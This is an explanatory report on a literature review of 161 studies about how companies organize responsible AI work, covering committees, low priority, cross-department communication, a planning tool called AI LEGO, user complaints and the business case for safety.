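The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases by keyword, looked through databases and journals in other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that were based on evidence from people working on AI in industry. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research. All nine had written papers that qualified, so they knew the field well but were partly summarizing their own work.

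Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined several methods. Only three used workplace observation, and only two used controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what people say about their own work. Interviews can show why a tester gave up on a finding, but not how many findings companies ignore or whether a committee prevented any harm.

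Most participants were in Western countries. The review puts the share of papers that included American participants at about 80 per cent by one count and 38 per cent by another. Nine papers included participants from Asia.

Most of the studies also looked at older kinds of machine learning, such as predictive models, not chatbots. The reviewers say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers may work quite differently from the companies in the review.

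### More formal roles and committees

Early studies often found that responsible AI work depended on a few volunteers. In one study, developers discovered biases "by happenstance". In another, employees were told to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias. Later studies describe more regular procedures.

| Type of work | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies from 2023 to August 2025 |
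|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model treats groups fairly | often nobody did it, or one person did it on their own initiative | in-house procedures; some teams check the data before they build anything |
| Explaining why a model gave an answer | individuals improvised | written goals and internal audits |
| Keeping records of design and testing | often missing, and companies rarely rewarded it | designated staff; part of some people's performance targets |
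| Involving users | companies saw the need but rarely did it | users help with testing, and their reports feed into audits |

The later studies mostly questioned different people at different companies, which weakens the comparison. Emmanuelle Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they too thought that AI ethics had become more important.

Recent studies also describe steering committees and oversight boards with members from several departments. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organizations in February and March 2024. About 52 per cent reported having a multidisciplinary responsible AI team, about 46 per cent reported an AI ethics board or similar body, and 25 per cent reported a top executive dedicated to responsible AI.

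These figures are probably too high for companies in general. The survey covered only organizations with annual revenue of about $500 million or more and left out those that saw no AI risks and expected no regulation. Many of the organizations used AI without developing it.

Even these executives reported a gap between policy and practice. Reuel and colleagues placed 9 per cent of organizations at the top level for their policies, roles and training, but only 0.8 per cent for safeguards in their AI systems. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave some points for a half-developed policy but none for a safeguard until the organization had fully introduced it.

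A new committee may also change very little. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on US HR departments, which became more professional in response to anti-discrimination laws. Companies set up procedures that could satisfy a court even if they treated people no differently. The reviewers think something similar may be starting in responsible AI work. Meta's chatbot rules, which several departments had approved, would fit that pattern.

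### Low priority

More than 120 of the 161 papers, or about three quarters, mention that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The share of companies that do this may be different, because a paper counts even if only some of its participants complained of it, and several papers may describe the same large companies.

Practitioners at different companies describe similar problems. Managers assigned engineers to build models first, so few were left to test for fairness or explain results. Product teams set timetables that left testers time only for superficial checks. People took on work outside their job descriptions and burned out. Start-ups found it even harder than large companies to make room for such work. Some of the newest studies report jobs dedicated to it, but far fewer than in ordinary development.

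The choice of participants could bias these results in either direction. People who do responsible AI work have an interest in saying that it needs more money. But companies that employ nobody to do this work rarely appear in the studies, and their record may be worse.

In an early study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry. Their most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that managers made trade-offs without enough information, and that incentives worked against them. Companies usually acted only after outside pressure.

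Rakova and colleagues then discussed their early results at a workshop during a machine learning conference. The workshop produced four recommendations, one of which was to let people at several levels of a company veto a decision. Participants also called for better communication within and between levels. Both are practitioners' proposals, and the workshop did not test whether a veto makes products safer.

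People with insecure jobs may hesitate to use a veto they have. *Walking the walk of AI ethics*, a 2023 study by Sanna Ali and co-authors, is one of three studies cited by Deng and colleagues that found insecure jobs in this field. The roles at risk included design, policy and work with users. The title of Ali's study also mentions the "individualization of risk", which suggests that employees who raise ethical problems bear much of the risk themselves. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 gave researchers at a frontier developer reason to worry about the same thing, whatever the company's motive.

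Only 13 per cent of executives in Reuel's survey said their organization saw responsible AI as slowing innovation, though many practitioners met resistance when their work delayed a launch. Both accounts can be right, because if testers get only the two days left before a launch, their work will not delay it.

### Explaining results and policies to other departments

Managers have trouble explaining policies, much as technical staff do with presenting test results. Deng and colleagues list five interview studies, published between 2021 and 2024, in which many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into tasks that engineers could carry out.

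A policy that requires fairness can be hard to apply because fairness can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a bank's policy says that its lending model must treat two groups fairly. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 of 100 would. A perfect model approves exactly those who would repay. This is fair if fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but not if it means equal approval rates, because the model approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. An engineer can't tell from the policy which definition the company wants, and a manager may not know that there is a choice.

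*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners and five workshops with 12 in total, six of whom had also been interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies.

Many practitioners did what the researchers call "bridging", which means helping colleagues from different professions understand each other. One product manager went through a model's errors with everyone at regular team meetings. A data scientist and some user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness measures using healthcare situations. A software engineer asked customer service managers what the measures meant for users.

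Other practitioners "piggybacked", attaching their work to something the company already required. One data scientist wrote a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. Every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy form before launch, so the data scientist's team added its fairness questions to it. Another participant scored models from 1 to 10, because engineers "just don't like low scores".

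The participants knew that a score is easy to understand but leaves out most of what users experience. The privacy form method works only at companies that have such a form, and everyone who used it worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees.

Much of this effort also went unnoticed. In her spare time, an engineer at a small company wrote an introduction to AI fairness that became standard material for new employees. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a colleague asked whether they hadn't already got the answer from the first one. If communication between departments depends on people like these, it may stop when they leave.

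### A tool for finding problems early

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight practitioners and then built a web tool to make this communication easier for teams that are still planning an AI system.

Developers describe their plan in blocks, one for each stage of development, such as collecting data or training the model. Designers, product managers and other colleagues then go through each block with a checklist. A language model generates fictional people the system might affect, to help staff think of problems they would otherwise miss.

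The researchers tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams. On average, the practitioners found almost three times as many problematic design choices with the tool (195 per cent more) as with Google Docs and an existing guide to possible harms. The problems found with the tool were also rated more likely to occur, with a median 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale.

This test is better evidence than an interview because it compares two ways of doing the same task. But it included only six teams, and a detailed checklist can be expected to produce a longer list of problems. The higher ratings suggest that the additional problems were not just trivial. The test measured only what people noticed in a plan, and a company may still launch after noticing a problem.

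Deng and colleagues found 19 papers that proposed tools for a particular use, industry or stage of development. In one, researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists on a template for assessing an AI system's effects. Participants liked that it matched the EU AI Act's requirements and suited their existing way of working. Such tools help when people don't understand a finding, so they would have done little at Cruise, where leaders understood the finding.

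A large company could measure whether such a tool prevents harm by introducing it in half of its product teams, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' confirmed user complaints a year later. Deaths and major accidents would be too rare for this comparison, but wrong medical advice or abusive answers might be common enough.

### What reaches the company from customer support

Before 2023, researchers found little evidence that companies involved users in AI risk work, although practitioners said they should. Since then, studies have described teams that keep databases of incidents reported by users. Most evidence from users still reaches teams after they have finished the main features, and often through user researchers instead of directly. Support channels are still weak, as in Allan Brooks's case with OpenAI.

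Support staff may hear concerns that developers underrate. One survey in the review found that a representative sample of Americans gave more weight than AI practitioners did to transparency, accountability and privacy. If engineers alone choose the labels for complaints, they may leave out labels for the concerns users care about most.

About 72 per cent of the executives in Reuel's survey said that employees and end users were critical in identifying and reducing risks such as invented facts and security threats. Yet few of their organizations gave employees continuing training in the subject. A support agent may therefore be expected to spot a dangerous answer without having been taught how to recognize one.

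Studies of data annotators, who label the examples used to train a model, find that many work for outside suppliers under tight deadlines and have few ways to tell the developer that its instructions are biased. A company that outsources customer support could easily create the same problem.

Complaints sometimes reach the wrong company. A firm that builds an app on another developer's model receives the users' messages but may know little about how the developer trained it, and the developer may never see those messages. In Reuel's survey, 88 per cent of organizations thought the model's developer was responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. If an app company takes this view and doesn't forward complaints, the developer may not learn about the problem.

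### The argument that safety pays

Practitioners often tell their leaders that responsible AI work is good for business because it keeps customers' trust, protects the brand and lowers the risk of lawsuits and fines. Deng and colleagues found that many used this as one of their main arguments. In a 2022 paper, Markus Zimmer and co-authors recommended that companies make the long-term financial value of such work a core part of their strategy.

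Executives are receptive to the business case for responsible AI. In Reuel's survey, 49 per cent of respondents said that their organization saw responsible AI as a tool for revenue growth, and 43 per cent said that it was necessary for safety and security. Respondents could choose both answers, so the figures do not show that organizations put revenue first.

Other researchers think the argument does damage. The review cites two papers, from 2019 and 2024, on organizations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. A third, also from 2024, described companies that followed ethical practices only when doing so suited their business. Practitioners in many studies shared this worry, expecting such arguments to produce superficial compliance.

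If a test protects both revenue and users, the company's motive for running it doesn't change how safe the users are. The motive matters when a safety measure costs more than it earns, such as a launch delay that mostly benefits people outside the company. A manager who has always justified her team by its financial returns will find it hard to defend a safeguard that loses money. She could use the profit argument where it is true, while saying openly that some safeguards are worth having at a loss.

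The review describes no study that compared work approved for its profits with work approved for other reasons, so both sides rely on what practitioners and researchers have seen in particular companies.

Customers can increase a company's support for safety work by asking for it. In two studies, work on explaining a model's answers gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Laws can also increase support. In all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first, and it was also the subject with the most established laws. Many European practitioners first learned about responsible AI through EU privacy rules. Expecting a law is sometimes enough for companies to hire staff and write policies.

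A legal duty has the advantage that nobody has to persuade the chief executive that it is profitable. But it can lead to committees and forms that change nothing, so regulators need to check what a company did about a risk as well as whether it filled in the forms.

### Finance, HR and marketing staff

Researchers have hardly studied the departments that set budgets, pay and advertising. Deng and colleagues write that existing work concentrates on machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers. They call for more research on product managers, executives, and legal, policy, compliance and procurement staff, but their list does not include finance, HR, marketing or customer support. Their review covers finance and HR mainly as fields where people use AI, for example to approve loans or choose job applicants.

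The individual studies have the same gap. The 23 participants in Deng and colleagues' 2023 study of collaboration were data scientists, designers and user researchers, product managers, engineers, research scientists and subject experts. Deng and colleagues suggested that later studies include sales, marketing and customer success (the staff who help customers use a product). The eight people Wu and colleagues interviewed before building their tool were developers, product managers and designers.

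This is partly because of how researchers recruit people. The 2023 study accepted only practitioners who had already worked on fairness. A marketing manager who promises that a chatbot will talk all night affects its risks, but she probably wouldn't answer an advertisement for people who work on responsible AI. Outsiders learn about her department mostly from lawsuits, leaks, company documents and news reports, which tend to cover failures.

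Even the survey of 1,000 organizations left out the heads of these departments. It began by asking executives for their job title, with options such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chief legal counsel. A chief financial officer or a head of HR or marketing would have had to choose "Other", which ended the survey.
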